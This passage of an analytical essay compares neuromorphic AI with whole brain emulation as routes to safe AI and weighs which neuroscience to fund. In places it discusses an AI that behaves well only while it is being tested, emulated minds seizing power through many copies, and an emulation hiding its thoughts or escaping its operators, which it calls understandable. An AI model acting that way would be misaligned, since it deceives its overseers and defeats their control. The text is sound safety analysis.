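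Chen and Macosko are not an independent source for the two-part theory, because they credit Byrnes with inspiring it and thank him for help with the writing. Their paper also had not been peer-reviewed when they posted it. The atlases are independent of Byrnes, but they show only where the cell types are, and other theories might also explain that pattern.

Supporters of the division also disagree about its boundaries. Chen and Macosko put the pallidum, part of the basal ganglia, in the steering subsystem, whereas Byrnes counts most of the basal ganglia as learning. A reader asked Byrnes whether curiosity might come from the way the cortex is organized rather than from a separate drive in the brainstem. He replied that when a connection runs between the two subsystems, it is somewhat arbitrary which one to credit. If the reader is right, anyone who copied the cortex into an AI would reproduce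 curiosity without copying the brainstem.

The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins accepts a similar division but draws the opposite conclusion about safety. He describes the neocortex as a model of the world with no goals of its own, and infers that a machine built like it would be safe. Byrnes answers that nobody plans to build a cortex alone, because a machine needs goals to be useful. He also thinks Hawkins is wrong to attribute noble aims, such as discovering how the universe works, to the cortex, and only hunger and lust to the older structures.

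Neither subsystem is entirely fixed or entirely blank. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the steering subsystem as relatively static but with some plasticity. Chen and Macosko say that puberty, body fat and social dominance all change the strength of innate drives. The division is therefore a useful approximation, and safety arguments depend only on its least controversial claim, that learning ability and innate drives rely on largely different circuits.

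### Which sources each kind of AI would copy

| Source of motivation | Where it is | Faithful emulation | AI that borrows only cortical learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate drives | Mostly hypothalamus and brainstem | Has them, if the scan and models cover these regions well | Lacks them unless designers add them |
| Method of learning | Mostly cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum | Has it | Has a simplified version |
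| Personal history | Strengths of synapses | Has it, if the emulation copies an individual | Lacks it |
| Current strength of each drive | Hormones and other signals from the body | Has it only with a good simulated body | Lacks it |

The entry for emulation in the first row is easy to get wrong because the structures involved are so small. Some steering cell types have only a few thousand neurons, and a scan could miss the entire hypothalamus and still meet Zanichelli and colleagues' 95% standard for a whole brain. A safety standard for scans should therefore list the structures a scan must capture, as well as give an overall percentage.

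The atlases also support the pessimistic view of what happens if neural modeling finishes last. Each cell type needs its own rules. The cortex has fewer types than the steering regions, and its cells are far more numerous and easier to find, so modelers will probably finish it first. Anyone who used their half-finished work would have good rules for learning and poor ones for human drives. Modelers could avoid this by starting with the hypothalamus, but AI builders would pay more for the cortex.

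A mind without human drives might still need some drives to become intelligent. Byrnes divides possible drives into those that any general intelligence needs, other human drives, and new ones that designers invent. He puts curiosity in the first group, perhaps along with an urge to pay attention to people and language. He puts compassion, guilt, loyalty and a sense of fairness in the second. His main evidence that intelligence doesn't require this second group is that some sociopaths understand other people, make elaborate plans and succeed at difficult work without being moved by ethics. People with autism or schizophrenia, and a patient without an amygdala, also have general intelligence, though their social drives differ widely.

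These cases show that intelligence can survive large changes in social drives, but not that it can develop without any. Byrnes notes that sociopaths are more interested in manipulating people than toys, so they have some social drives. A child with no interest in people might never learn to speak. But a designer could include an urge to listen to people without including an urge to be good to them.

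To judge whether a proposed brain-inspired AI would have human motivations, one should start with its reward function. If the reward is a company's bank balance, the designers have given the AI a drive that no human has, however closely its neurons resemble ours. One should then check whether the AI keeps behaving well when this brings no extra reward. An AI that learned to be helpful only because people rewarded it might stop once it could get the reward another way, whereas one that valued people's welfare would have a reason to continue. A capable AI could recognize such a test and behave well until it was over, so passing would be weaker evidence than failing.

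### Why Bostrom ranked neuromorphic AI last

Bostrom ranked neuromorphic AI last because it would be as messy as a brain but lack human values. When Eth restated the ranking in 2017, many safety researchers pictured synthetic AI as an abstract agent that maximizes a stated goal. The designers of such an agent would at least know where to find its goal.

Eth adds reasons to trust an emulation even if something goes wrong. None of the seven billion human-level minds alive when he wrote had taken over the world, and psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to screen people for antisocial tendencies. But that screening would work only while an emulation remained close to an ordinary human. *Superintelligence 27* notes that people would know much less about how modified emulations would behave.

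Eth and Bostrom disagree about whether to prefer emulation or synthetic AI. Bostrom expects synthetic AI to become the more powerful of the two in the end. If emulations come first, humanity has to survive their arrival and then the later arrival of synthetic AI. Let e be the chance that the arrival of emulations ends in catastrophe, q the chance that synthetic AI does so when emulations help build it, and p the chance if people build it without them. Emulation first is then safer only if:

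1 − (1 − e)(1 − q) < p

If p were 30% and e were 5%, q would have to be below about 26%. Eth thinks emulations could reduce the risk by at least that much. They could think faster and give an AI far more examples of human judgment to learn from. *Superintelligence 27* adds that emulations would be closer in speed to the new AI, which should make the AI easier to control. But if emulations arrive in a highly competitive economy, their employers might rush to build synthetic AI and skip the safeguards. The calculation also leaves out the chance that work on emulation produces neuromorphic AI first, which is why Bostrom is cautious about the whole route.

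### Whether the ranking still holds

One objection is that an AI that learns the way a human cortex does might acquire human concepts. Eth calls it a Herculean task to specify fairness or happiness in terms a synthetic AI would understand. A neuromorphic AI that grew up among people might already have both concepts. That would be progress, but its designers would still have to make it care about them, which is the harder half of the problem. Sociopaths can answer questions about honor correctly without being motivated by it. Designers would also have to find the concept of fairness inside a network that had learned it in its own way, the same problem that arose in the evolution of compassion.

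Designers might instead copy human social drives on purpose. Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, a podcast interview with Byrnes, distinguishes "social-instinct AGI", which would have drives like those behind human kindness, from "controlled AGI", which would depend on its designers' control. If someone worked out how social drives operate and persuaded AI companies to use them, neuromorphic AI might move well up the ranking. Its rewards come from a separate part, so designers would at least know where to put the drives.

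Researchers would probably need much longer to understand kindness than curiosity. AI researchers have already built programs that seek novelty, because some games are almost impossible to learn without it. Software can also easily detect whether a recording contains speech. Byrnes therefore thinks researchers might need only a few attempts to build a minimal steering subsystem that is good enough for intelligence but not for safety. Human social drives, however, may depend on hundreds of rare cell types that nobody has studied. Companies also have a commercial reason to add curiosity, since an AI without it would perform badly, but they have no similar reason to wait until they can add compassion.

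Chen and Macosko suggest that synthetic AI has the bigger problem. Developers usually train a language model first and then adjust it with a reward model based on people's ratings of its answers. Evolution gave animals many competing drives that restrain each other, and Chen and Macosko suspect that AI is hard to align partly because it has nothing as rich. But creatures with many drives can still behave badly. The same paper attributes obesity and addiction to people satisfying ancient drives in an environment full of sugar and drugs, and compares them to an AI that spun a racing boat in circles to collect points. A neuromorphic AI with an accurate set of human drives might also satisfy them in ways its designers would hate.

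Synthetic AI has changed the most since Bostrom made his ranking. The behavior of language models depends on billions of learned numbers rather than a designed goal that engineers can read, so they are opaque in much the same way as neuromorphic AI would be. They also learn from text in which people apologize, keep promises and object to cruelty, and they can reproduce these patterns. Synthetic AI has therefore lost much of its advantage in clarity but may have gained some human-like dispositions, and both changes undermine Bostrom's comparison.

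It is uncertain how deep those dispositions go. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* cites language models as evidence that a somewhat accurate imitation of a person is much easier to produce than a system that generalizes as people do. A model might respond kindly in situations like those in its training but behave quite differently in a new one. A model can also learn from the many lies and threats people have written. Byrnes does not think recent progress in AI removes the danger, because he expects more capable systems to depend on explicit reward functions.

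Builders of neuromorphic AI can train it on human text too. The comparison between neuromorphic and synthetic AI then depends mostly on what each learns from and is rewarded for, and very little on how closely it resembles a brain. Bostrom's reasons for placing neuromorphic AI below synthetic AI are therefore much weaker than they were in 2014. His reasons for expecting an emulation to have the most human values still hold if the emulation is faithful, but not if it is distorted or its builders fill gaps with machine learning.

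### Why a faithful emulation could still be dangerous

Human motivations include cruelty, greed and a desire for power. A reader of *Superintelligence 27* proposed emulating elephants, which don't hunt or make war, but another pointed out that elephants kill hundreds of people a year. Choosing a kind person to copy seems more promising. Eth expects the first emulations to be more ethical than average, because copying someone much better than most people would get more support than copying someone much worse. But rich or powerful people might have themselves copied, and public approval would matter less once emulations became profitable.

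#### Power and copying

The fact that nobody has taken over the world is only weak evidence that an emulation couldn't. A human would-be dictator needs thousands of people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or inform on the others. If an emulated dictator had 10,000 copies running at five times normal speed, they could do the work of 50,000 people, and they would all start with the same aims. The copies might disagree as their experiences diverged, but a plot could succeed before then.

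*Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarizes a workshop where the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, discussed this danger. Koene, who founded Carboncopies, asked whether emulation would help people keep up with AI or let a single bad actor dominate everyone else. Jaan Tallinn, who cofounded Skype and two organizations that study catastrophic risks, doubted that people could keep up this way and compared it to trying to help horses compete with cars.

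Computer security affects how far this danger spreads. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computers, and more likely to destabilize world politics if computing time is easy to steal. A thief could run stolen copies of an emulation on stolen machines, and the emulation's good character would not protect it from the thief. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favor publishing emulation technology openly, which they think would make it safer if computers can be secured but perhaps more dangerous if they cannot.

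#### Speed and the order of the technologies

Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation is safer if it arrives soon, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. This agrees with Hanson's case for finishing computing last. Eth reports that Hanson expects emulations to eventually run at about 1,000 times human speed in typical cases, whereas the 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition expects at most about five times. For each day a government spent responding, an emulation would have almost three years to plan at 1,000 times human speed, but only five days at five times.

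Eckersley and Sandberg's other conclusion about order conflicts with both Hanson's view and the spillover argument. They say it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, so that neural modeling finishes last. If technicians had already scanned many people when the models began to work, more emulations would exist at the start, and they would not all be copies of one person. Eckersley and Sandberg call this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario. They also compare only futures in which emulation arrives, so the prediction does not address the worry that the same order would produce neuromorphic AI first.

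#### Editing

An emulation may not keep its original motives for long. Salamon argues that whole brain emulation is not a stable resting point, though she thinks it could help people build safe AI. Eth expects emulations to avoid changes that would make them someone they didn't want to be, but he accepts that every modification risks some drift in values. If each change had a 1% chance of causing serious drift, an emulation that made 100 changes would have a 63% chance of drifting seriously at least once.

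Other people may change an emulation's motivations. At the Carboncopies workshop, Tallinn suggested that an emulation might gain some advantage by giving up part of its humanity, which could lead to highly capable minds that are not quite human. Competition might encourage this, but it might also reward good qualities. Eth reports that Hanson predicts a competitive economy would favor patient, careful, law-abiding and trustworthy emulations, though Hanson considers the evidence for the last two traits weak. But an employer who selects workers for profit would favor trustworthiness only to the extent that it increased profit.

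Editing for safety could also go badly. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical emulation called Emma, which a company assembles from thousands of people's brain scans. The company repeatedly deceives her into thinking she has escaped, and watches what she does. If she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It induces fear or anxiety whenever she has a forbidden thought, until she stops having it. By the end, she is averse to reflecting on her own values.

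Emma goes through about 10 million years of experience in just under two calendar years before her first release. If emulations can run only five times as fast as people, this would take around a million copies working in parallel. Bradley and Saad use the story to identify ten wrongs that developers could easily commit while making such a mind safe, not as a forecast, and they argue for delaying its creation until someone can avoid them. The story also shows why inherited values may not last. If the company edits human motives because it doesn't trust them, the final product's safety depends on that editing, as it would with any other AI.

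#### Psychological strain

An ordinary person might not stay ordinary in an emulation's position. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an uploaded human as very powerful and disconnected from humanity. An emulation running fast would wait hours of its own time for a friend to finish a sentence, and one running slowly would see its friends grow old in what felt like months. In Gizmodo's *Would It Be Evil to Build a Functional Brain*, Sandberg notes that emulations could also face illegal copying, unwanted editing and instant erasure.

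A faithful copy of a person would also feel human fear and anger at mistreatment. If it discovered that its employer could erase it, it might hide its thoughts, look for allies or try to escape, as a person might, and this wouldn't mean the emulation had failed. Operators could reduce the danger by giving emulations legal protection, the company of others running at the same speed, and some control over changes to their minds. These measures would cost money and limit what owners could do, so companies under competitive pressure would have a reason to resist them.

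## How to choose which research to speed up

Suppose a funder with $100 million thinks a faithful emulation would be safer than neuromorphic AI. The funder could support neural modeling, scanning, or neither. AI companies already spend so much on computing that a grant there would change little. People who worry about AI risk have argued for each choice, and they disagree mostly about what the research would produce on the way to emulation.

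### The case for neural modeling

If neural modeling is the last technology to be finished, only faster progress in modeling can bring emulation sooner. Salamon and Shulman made roughly this case in their talk on emulation as a platform for safe AI, given at AGI-11 in 2011 (MIRI, 2014).

Salamon said that hardware was hard to influence and that efforts to automate brain imaging were already having some success. Computational neuroscience seemed the most likely bottleneck of the three inputs, and more research money could help there.

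The main benefit Salamon hoped for was time. If the leading team were four years ahead of its rivals, as the US was with the nuclear bomb, emulations running 1,000 times as fast as people could spend 4,000 years of their own time on safety. At the fivefold speed described as realistic in the 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition, they would get 20 years. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, the abstract of her talk, she adds that people could use existing psychology to choose whom to copy and design institutions in advance. Fast emulations would also have more time to think for each unit of computing, so they might rely on theory where others would use brute force.

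Salamon herself raised the main objection, which is that all three inputs also speed up brain-like AI. She was most uncertain about whether anyone could make emulation come first, and she concluded only that speeding up emulation was worth investigating. "Computational neuroscience" is also too broad a target for a grant, because it includes theories of how brains learn, which AI builders want most.

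### The case for scanning

In the online discussions of the 2010s, one person offered the opposite advice as a guess. They suggested improving scanners but not neuron models, because only the models seemed likely to help people build neuromorphic AI.

A reader of the advice doubted that any research could improve brain imaging without helping machine learning, because scientists will collect data from pieces of brains for decades before anyone scans a whole human brain, and somebody will use those data. A neural network could learn to imitate recorded brain activity much as language models learn to imitate text. The author replied that evolution fitted the brain's wiring to the behavior of real neurons, so copying the wiring might not help artificial ones, but admitted not having considered imitating activity. The objection about imitation applies mainly to recordings of brain activity, since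 images of dead tissue contain no activity to imitate. The advice is therefore easier to defend if "scanning" means imaging structure only.

#### Why the advice conflicts with the argument behind it

Funding scanners speeds up scanning but not modeling, which makes modeling more likely to finish last. The spillover argument implies that this order is dangerous, so anyone who wanted to prevent it would speed up modeling. Hanson's worry about suddenness is also a reason to do so.

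The gap is a better guide than the order for choosing which research to speed up. Faster scanning brings emulation forward only if scanning is the last technology emulation needs, and the same is true of neuromorphic AI. In the illustrative cases below, computing is ready early and a grant makes scanning ready ten years sooner for both purposes.

| Emulation is waiting for | Neuromorphic AI is waiting for | Emulation arrives | Neuromorphic AI arrives | Gap |
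|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning (2070), with modeling ready in 2062 | Modeling (2050) | 2070 → 2062 | 2050 → 2050 | 20 → 12 years |
| Modeling (2070) | Modeling (2050) | 2070 → 2070 | 2050 → 2050 | 20 → 20 years |
| Modeling (2070) | Scanning (2055), with modeling ready in 2045 | 2070 → 2070 | 2055 → 2045 | 15 → 25 years |

In the first case, the grant makes modeling finish last instead of scanning, but the gap shrinks by eight years. The advice therefore works there, even though it produces the feared order. It achieves nothing in the second case and does harm in the third.

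The odds are perhaps two to one that modeling will finish last anyway, so the first case is less likely. Scans of small animals would also help modelers, which complicates the second case. If the scans brought modeling forward by five years for both emulation and neuromorphic AI, each would arrive five years sooner. The gap between them would stay at 20 years, but safety researchers would have five years less to prepare.

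### Mapping the brain's innate drives

Byrnes supports connectomics for a reason that doesn't depend on emulation. He wants researchers to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks generate human social drives, before they understand how the cortex learns. If they understood the cortex first, people would have the algorithms for a capable AI without knowing how to make it compassionate. Neuroscience is currently going in that order because most researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex.

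He expects wiring maps to help much more with the hypothalamus and brainstem than with the cortex. A map of the cortex mostly records what an animal has learned and shows only indirectly how it learned it. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialized circuits that few people have tried to measure, so cheap maps would be a great help, though researchers would still have to interpret them and do follow-up experiments.

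Byrnes also thinks brain maps could improve emulation's chances. If complete human connectomes existed before anyone understood the brain well enough to build brain-like AI, the two technologies might arrive at nearly the same time, and a very secretive project might get a few years in which only emulations existed. But he gives several reasons emulation could still take years longer. For example, an adult's memories might not translate cleanly into a form suited to computer chips, and an adult mind is adapted to one particular body.

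In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne base a funding proposal on the first part of this case. They ask the US Congress for $30 million a year over five years to map the brains of five small mammals with contrasting social habits: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles are monogamous, tree shrews are highly territorial, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies. Comparing their reward circuits might show AI developers how to design rewards that produce cooperative behavior. About $50 million of the total would pay for equipment and $100 million for running costs.

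The plan has several weaknesses:

- **Schedule.** The team would release a pilot of 10 mm³ in the first year and a whole male mouse brain, 50 times larger, by the end of the second. A connectomics engineer at Princeton told Byrnes in 2023 that a mouse connectome within a decade would be somewhat optimistic.
- **Cost.** The budget works out at $30 million per brain, whereas Schons expects the first mouse connectome to cost a few hundred million.
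- **Interests.** Payne runs E11 Bio, and Marblestone cofounded the organization that launched it, so both have a stake in this technology.
- **Species.** Byrnes suspects that the innate drives behind human social life differ even from those of chimpanzees, so a vole may be a poor guide.
- **Spillover.** A map of the whole brain includes the cortex, and the data would be open to everyone.

The last two problems would shrink if the funder paid for scans of the human hypothalamus instead. The hypothalamus has about the volume of eight mouse brains, so scanning it would cost around $240 million at $30 million per mouse brain, or ten times as much if Schons's figure is closer. The map would leave out many of the region's connections with the rest of the brain, but it would describe human drives and reveal little about how the cortex learns.

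### Nanoscale probes

Eth would fund nanoscale probes that record inside living synapses, because he thinks emulation needs them more than neuromorphic AI does. He also prefers speeding up a protective technology to slowing down a dangerous one. Fewer people work on protective technologies, so each additional researcher makes more of a difference, and calls for a slowdown could provoke a backlash or leave the field to the least careful researchers.

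One objection to speeding up probes is that they record what living circuits do, which is the information AI builders lack. Eth accepts that probes would help neuromorphic AI relative to synthetic AI. But he argues that emulation and neuromorphic AI will probably arrive close together because they need similar knowledge, whereas neuromorphic and synthetic AI could arrive far apart. A small speedup is therefore more likely to change whether emulation or neuromorphic AI comes first than whether neuromorphic or synthetic AI does.

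This reply depends on how likely synthetic AI is to come first. Suppose emulation could arrive anywhere from 5 years before neuromorphic AI to 15 years after it, with every date equally likely. Suppose also that probes bring emulation forward by two years relative to neuromorphic AI, and neuromorphic AI forward by two years relative to synthetic AI. If the two comparisons are independent, we can multiply the chances that neuromorphic AI beats each rival:

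| When neuromorphic AI arrives, compared with synthetic AI | Neuromorphic AI first, without probes | Neuromorphic AI first, with probes |
|---|---|---|
| From 30 years earlier to 30 years later | 15/20 × 30/60 = 37.5% | 13/20 × 32/60 = 34.7% |
| From 10 years earlier to 50 years later | 15/20 × 10/60 = 12.5% | 13/20 × 12/60 = 13% |

Eth's conclusion holds in the first row, where synthetic and neuromorphic AI are equally likely to arrive first. It fails in the second, where synthetic AI is more likely to arrive first, because emulation arriving before neuromorphic AI matters only if synthetic AI hasn't already arrived. The second row is closer to the situation in 2026. The difference there is only half a percentage point, which is a weak reason to oppose probes, but little of the safety case for them remains.

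### Davidad's uploading proposal

In 2023 the AI safety researcher known as davidad presented a more ambitious plan, which was to fund scanning and modeling together. He thought it might produce human emulations before 2040, given unlimited money. The hope was to copy AI safety researchers and run the copies faster than living people. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* records a discussion of the plan among davidad, Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI and the organizer.

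Davidad argued that a scan would need the wiring and the amounts of dozens of membrane proteins, but could ignore most of the cell's other chemistry. He reasoned that people react quickly, so single neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can diffuse across a synapse but not much farther, so the rest of the signaling must be electrical, and electrical signals in tissue depend on cell membranes. He gave about a 70% chance that labeling the membrane proteins would be a serious obstacle, and about a 30% chance that glia would be one.

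He then estimated the cost of imaging. The brain and spinal cord have a volume of about 1.4 liters, which becomes 1.9 m³ if technicians swell the tissue 11-fold in each direction. A light-sheet microscope that covers 10⁻¹⁴ m³ per second would need 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds to image it all. Finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each.

Synchrotron X-rays would be far cheaper, at about $3 billion for 300 beamlines, but this estimate assumes that scanning gets ten times faster. X-rays can also distinguish very few protein labels, so they would work only if a synapse's proteins are predictable from its shape. To find out, researchers would first have to label proteins in samples from every brain region. The microscope estimate is uncertain too. It is about 350 times the $0.34 billion implied by Collins and colleagues' figures, because davidad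 assumed slower microscopes and more tissue expansion.

Asked how he would start spending $1 billion, he listed:

- two approaches to labeling membrane proteins
- a synchrotron beamline for brain imaging
- human brain organoids, which are small clumps of neurons grown in a dish
- light-sheet microscopes and robots to build more of them
- a machine-learning team to predict a neuron's behavior from its scan
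- a finished emulation of the worm *C. elegans*
- long shots, including tiny implants that report by ultrasound

The organoid work and the machine-learning team's work are both neural modeling. Technicians can make an organoid thin enough to record every neuron while it is alive, then scan it and check whether a model built from the scan reproduces the recordings. This test could show whether structure predicts function in human cells. The organizer pointed out that an organoid has no behavior to check, whereas researchers could test whether an emulated worm looks for food where the original had learned to look. Sandberg worried that researchers would adjust parameters endlessly and mistake a good fit for a good explanation.

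A more serious objection is that these emulations probably couldn't learn. One commenter said that AI systems could already do what a person does in a few seconds, and that people stand out in work that takes days or weeks and changes their synapses. The organizer wondered whether a mathematics prodigy, copied just before an exam, might still solve the problems without forming new memories. Even if that worked, safety research takes longer than an exam. Davidad agreed that emulations made by any process he knew of probably couldn't form memories. He also didn't think emulation would save the world even if that problem were solved, which was partly why he was no longer pursuing it.

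Computing is no longer the best reason to reject the plan. Another commenter calculated that one emulation would need 300,000 times the processing power GPT-4 did, or 1.2 million Nvidia A100 chips costing $30 billion. The 2026 memo's central estimate is about 20,000 of the newer H100 chips. Both estimates are rough.

### The case for funding neither

According to the net-harm argument, solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems on the way to emulation would make things worse. On this view, AI safety research that publicly studied how advanced AI works failed to make AI safe and helped others make it more powerful, and emulation research would have the same trouble. Secrecy is an unlikely solution because the project would have to be huge, last for years and never leak.

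On this view, the danger comes from making emulation a goal. The author thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to put the brain's useful algorithms into a computer any time soon, but a serious emulation project would have to do so.

#### Whether it applies to scanning

The argument is that a line of research either leads to a powerful emulation, and so produces powerful parts along the way, or doesn't, and so isn't worth funding. This holds for emulation research as a whole but not for each component. A complete map of a brain is necessary for emulation, but like a large computer, it can't do anything by itself. The author partly concedes this, admitting to believing "a little bit" that connectomics could be helpful because it doesn't try to work out how the brain learns.

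The range of 5% to 95% is also hard to apply to scanning. A mouse brain has 0.04% of the volume of a human one, so if progress is measured by volume, even five mammal connectomes would be far below the danger zone. If it is measured by methods, scanning may be well past 5%, since technicians can already do most of the steps on a small scale. Neither measure shows how much an AI company would gain.

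Scans are more dangerous when they record more than wiring. Protein labels help modelers infer how synapses behave, and scans of tissue fixed at different times after learning might help them infer the learning rules. A scanning project that also collected these data would be doing some of the research that the net-harm argument is about. The argument therefore applies strongly to models of learning, less to scans with many molecular labels, and only weakly to plain wiring maps.

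#### How large the harm might be

The 2026 memo estimates how much $100 million of emulation research would speed up AI. It classifies 20 major advances in deep learning and finds a strong influence from neuroscience in two, a weak one in five and none in the other 13. The two are the original idea of a neural network and convolutional networks. From this history and from spending figures, it guesses that neuroscience contributes 3% of AI progress. The investment would equal about 7% of one year's spending on relevant neuroscience, so:

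3% × 7% × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The memo calls this negligible. A defender of the net-harm argument could reply that emulation research, unlike most neuroscience, aims at a working mind. If it were 100 times as useful to AI builders as average neuroscience, the same $100 million would bring AI forward by about 80 days.

### If synthetic AI arrives first

The safety case for speeding up emulation is much weaker if synthetic AI arrives first, and by late 2026 synthetic AI was far ahead. Anthropic said in September that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, although the ratings came from its own models. OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Some forecasters expect much slower progress. Among experts in a Forecasting Research Institute survey that spring who expected AGI this century, the median forecast was 2050,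 around Schons's optimistic date for human emulation.

Emulations that arrived after AGI would struggle to compete with it. The memo estimates that an hour of human-equivalent thought from an emulation would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional, and AGI could transform the economy only if it cost no more than human workers. According to the memo, emulations would therefore have a role during the transition only if governments agreed to stop AI development and kept to the agreement long enough for someone to build them.

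#### What $100 million would buy

The memo measures an investment's value as the reduction in existential risk, in basis points, per billion dollars. Existential risk means the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, and a basis point is 0.01 percentage points. An investment worth 1 basis point per billion would lower the risk from, say, 10% to 9.99% for every billion dollars spent.

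The estimate for $100 million has four steps:

1. If AGI is ten years away, all emulation research before then might save two months of the work that remains afterward. The investment would be about 15% of that research, so it would save 0.3 months, or nine days.
2. Those nine days matter only if the moratorium would have collapsed during them. Let h be the chance of collapse per month, T the 12 months needed to build an emulation, and Δ the time saved. The probability is about hΔe^(−hT), which is highest when h = 1/T. It is then 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or 0.9%. The memo uses 0.3%, since the real value of h is unlikely to be the ideal one.
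3. The chance that emulations would be useful and that countries would agree on a moratorium is about 1%.
4. In that situation, having emulations before the moratorium collapses would lower existential risk by 10 percentage points.

Multiplying 0.3% by 1% by 10% gives a risk reduction of three in a million, or 0.03 basis points. Spending $100 million therefore reduces risk at a rate of 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. The rate falls from 1.5 for $10 million to 0.05 for $1 billion, because larger sums save little additional time.

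The third step affects the result most. A funder who thought the chance was 20% would calculate a value 20 times higher. Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some training in 2026 over safety problems, but each pause was one company's decision, and a global moratorium would require rival governments to trust each other to comply.

The benefit is so small that the supposedly negligible harm may be larger. Suppose an extra year of preparation for AGI would lower existential risk by one percentage point. Losing 0.8 days of it would then raise the risk by about 22 in a million, seven times the benefit. The harm and benefit would be equal if an extra year lowered the risk by about 0.14 percentage points. Many people who worry about AI would expect a larger reduction than that, so on the memo's figures they should not fund emulation for its own sake. But the harm is as uncertain as the benefit, since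 the memo's most likely value for neuroscience's contribution to AI is zero.

The calculation leaves out what brain research might teach people about making synthetic AI safe. Marblestone and Payne's project would aim to provide such lessons within five years, so it could still matter if synthetic AI came first. The memo says that useful findings about reward circuits could appear long before an emulation does, but that they are probably unnecessary because language models already contain a lot of information about human values. A model can have that information without being motivated by those values, though, so research on the circuits behind human motives may still be useful.

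### A decision procedure

A funder could work through these steps in order:

1. **Estimate the chance that emulation arrives in time to matter.** It has to arrive before powerful synthetic AI or during a moratorium. If the chance is only a few percent, skip to step 4.
2. **Work out what emulation and neuromorphic AI are each waiting for.** If emulation alone is waiting for a technology, fund that technology. If neuromorphic AI alone is waiting for it, don't.
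3. **If both are waiting for the same technology, fund only the parts that AI builders don't need.** For modeling, these include rules for rare cell types and tests of whether an emulation has kept its original's motives. General learning rules should come last.
4. **Ask whether the project would be worth its cost if nobody ever built an emulation.** Maps of the circuits behind social drives might pass because of their value for AI safety and medicine. A fleet of microscopes for human brains would not.

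In late 2026, the first step leads most funders to the fourth, where the best candidate is a map of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Starting with a pilot that costs a few million dollars would be sensible, because nobody has shown that such a map can improve an AI's motives.

Some observations should change the choice:

| Observation | What the funder should do |
|---|---|
| Models predict how mouse neurons behave from a scan alone | Consider human scanning, which is then more likely to finish last |
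| Wiring from the cortex makes AI learn better than the best ordinary networks do | Stop funding open maps of the cortex |
| A company has already found the brain's learning rules but not yet built a dangerous AI with them | Reconsider emulation, which would then add less danger |
| Countries agree on a moratorium and can verify that others comply | Fund the technology that emulation is waiting for |
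| Progress in synthetic AI stalls for several years | Go back to step 1 with later dates for AGI |
| Maps of reward circuits don't help anyone to design better rewards | Stop funding them as AI safety research |

The third observation comes from the net-harm argument's author, who allows that racing to finish an emulation could be worthwhile in that situation. This observation would be the hardest to act on, because the company would have good reason to keep its discovery secret.
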